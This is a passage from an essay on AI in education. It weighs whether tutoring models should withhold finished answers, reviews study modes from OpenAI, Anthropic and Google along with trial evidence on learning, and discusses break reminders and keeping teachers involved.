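Students may also ignore help they have to ask for. In *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026), students turned from drafting to an optional AI assistant for only 1% of their drafts. When the software gave them feedback and let them choose which suggestions to follow, they chose at least one for 63% of drafts.

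### Should a model refuse to write the text?

*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (Liu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how American university writing centres began around the 1940s by correcting students' papers, then some forty years later started encouraging students to make their own corrections. The researchers' AI tool, Writor, takes the later approach and discusses a draft without producing text to copy. Thirty writing instructors, tutors and AI researchers reviewed it and considered its feedback at least as good as that of ordinary chatbots. The review didn't test whether students' writing improved.

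The argument for a model refusing to do users' work for them is that people learn from effort and often skip it if they can. In the Turkish experiment, for example, students who used the hints-only tutor avoided the drop in exam scores that followed use of the open chatbot. But a finished example can also teach, as the AI's cover letters did in Lira and colleagues' experiments.

These results are compatible, partly because the people who saw the AI's cover letter then had to rewrite a different one. They couldn't hand in the example, whereas a pupil who gets the solution to her homework can hand that in. A tutor could therefore refuse to write a student's essay on carbon capture but show her a good essay on another topic.

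Examples are probably best for teaching layout and wording, and for learners who don't yet know what good work looks like and so may be unable to answer a question such as "Is your structure effective?" Refusal is probably better for teaching someone to plan an argument, provided they know enough to use a hint.

Refusing to give full answers doesn't guarantee that people will make an effort, however. Fan points out that people can use hints passively and that someone who gets a full answer may check it carefully. A student could keep asking for hints until they add up to the answer. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies in which people learned most from designs that left them largely in control, but only 21% of those studies had enough participants.

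### Study modes and company policies

OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), it uses questions, hints and quizzes instead of giving answers outright. At launch it ran on written instructions to the model rather than special training, and OpenAI warned that its behaviour could be inconsistent. Anthropic's *Navigating AI in education together* describes a similar learning mode for Claude as a "thinking partner—not answer machine". Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs* reported that Anthropic offered this mode first to universities and later to all users. Google's Gemini has a comparable mode called Guided Learning.

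Users can switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation. This suits an adult who wants to learn about one topic but only needs to finish a task on another. But a student with an essay due at midnight can also switch it off, and she probably needs the practice most.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams. The comparison group used resources such as Google and YouTube, without AI summaries. Students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but in neuroscience the difference could have been due to chance.

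Exam scores are much better evidence than satisfaction. But the comparison group had no AI, so the trial can't show whether study mode is better than ordinary ChatGPT, which is the alternative ChatGPT users have. The trial also didn't test writing.

To find out whether such gains last, OpenAI has developed a new set of measures with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. They are testing the measures over several months with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* expresses suspicion of a company that invents a new measure to show that its product works. That is a good reason to ask for ordinary exam results as well, but OpenAI is right that one exam can't show a lasting effect.

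Companies could also train the user instead of restricting the model. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment by Bocconi University researchers with more than 1,000 students. Access to ChatGPT improved the quality and coherence of their work on an assignment, while an exercise in causal reasoning broadened their ideas. A student can use what she learned from such an exercise even without a model, so it would be worth testing whether the benefit lasts.

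Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the model should behave, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for computer code may not want to learn programming, but the model should respond differently to someone who has said she wants to improve. This standard is sensible, but students who ask for an essay rarely say whether they want to become better writers.

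### Sending people back to each other

There is even less evidence on how to protect social skills. The best evidence for planned breaks is Zhao and colleagues' two-week trial, which found slightly more contact but didn't measure social skill. The comparison group took a day off from AI, so the trial also can't show whether a single day without it helps.

Usage limits are easier to live with than a two-week break. China's rules already include them, and ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025. No published trial appears to have tested whether either measure increases contact with other people. Someone who closes ChatGPT after a reminder may open a video app instead of phoning a friend. Time may also be the wrong thing to limit, since heavier users gained no more than lighter ones from the break in Zhao and colleagues' study.

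Another approach is to keep a teacher or tutor involved. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, tested a tool that suggests comments for teaching assistants to adopt or edit when they give feedback on students' essays. In a randomized trial with 354 students, those who got this feedback revised their essays 0.50 SD better than those whose teaching assistants worked without AI. The result shows that AI can improve feedback without replacing the teacher, but not that students would write their next essay better, because the trial measured revisions of essays that already had comments. The experts who reviewed Writor similarly thought it could prepare students for a session with a human tutor.

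A chatbot could do something similar for the man who lied to his friend and went to the beach. It could ask what he thinks hurt her most, let him try out an apology in his own words, and then suggest that he call her. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether the chatbot suggests calling. They would record whether people call, and ask the friends how well the caller listened, without telling them which version he had used.
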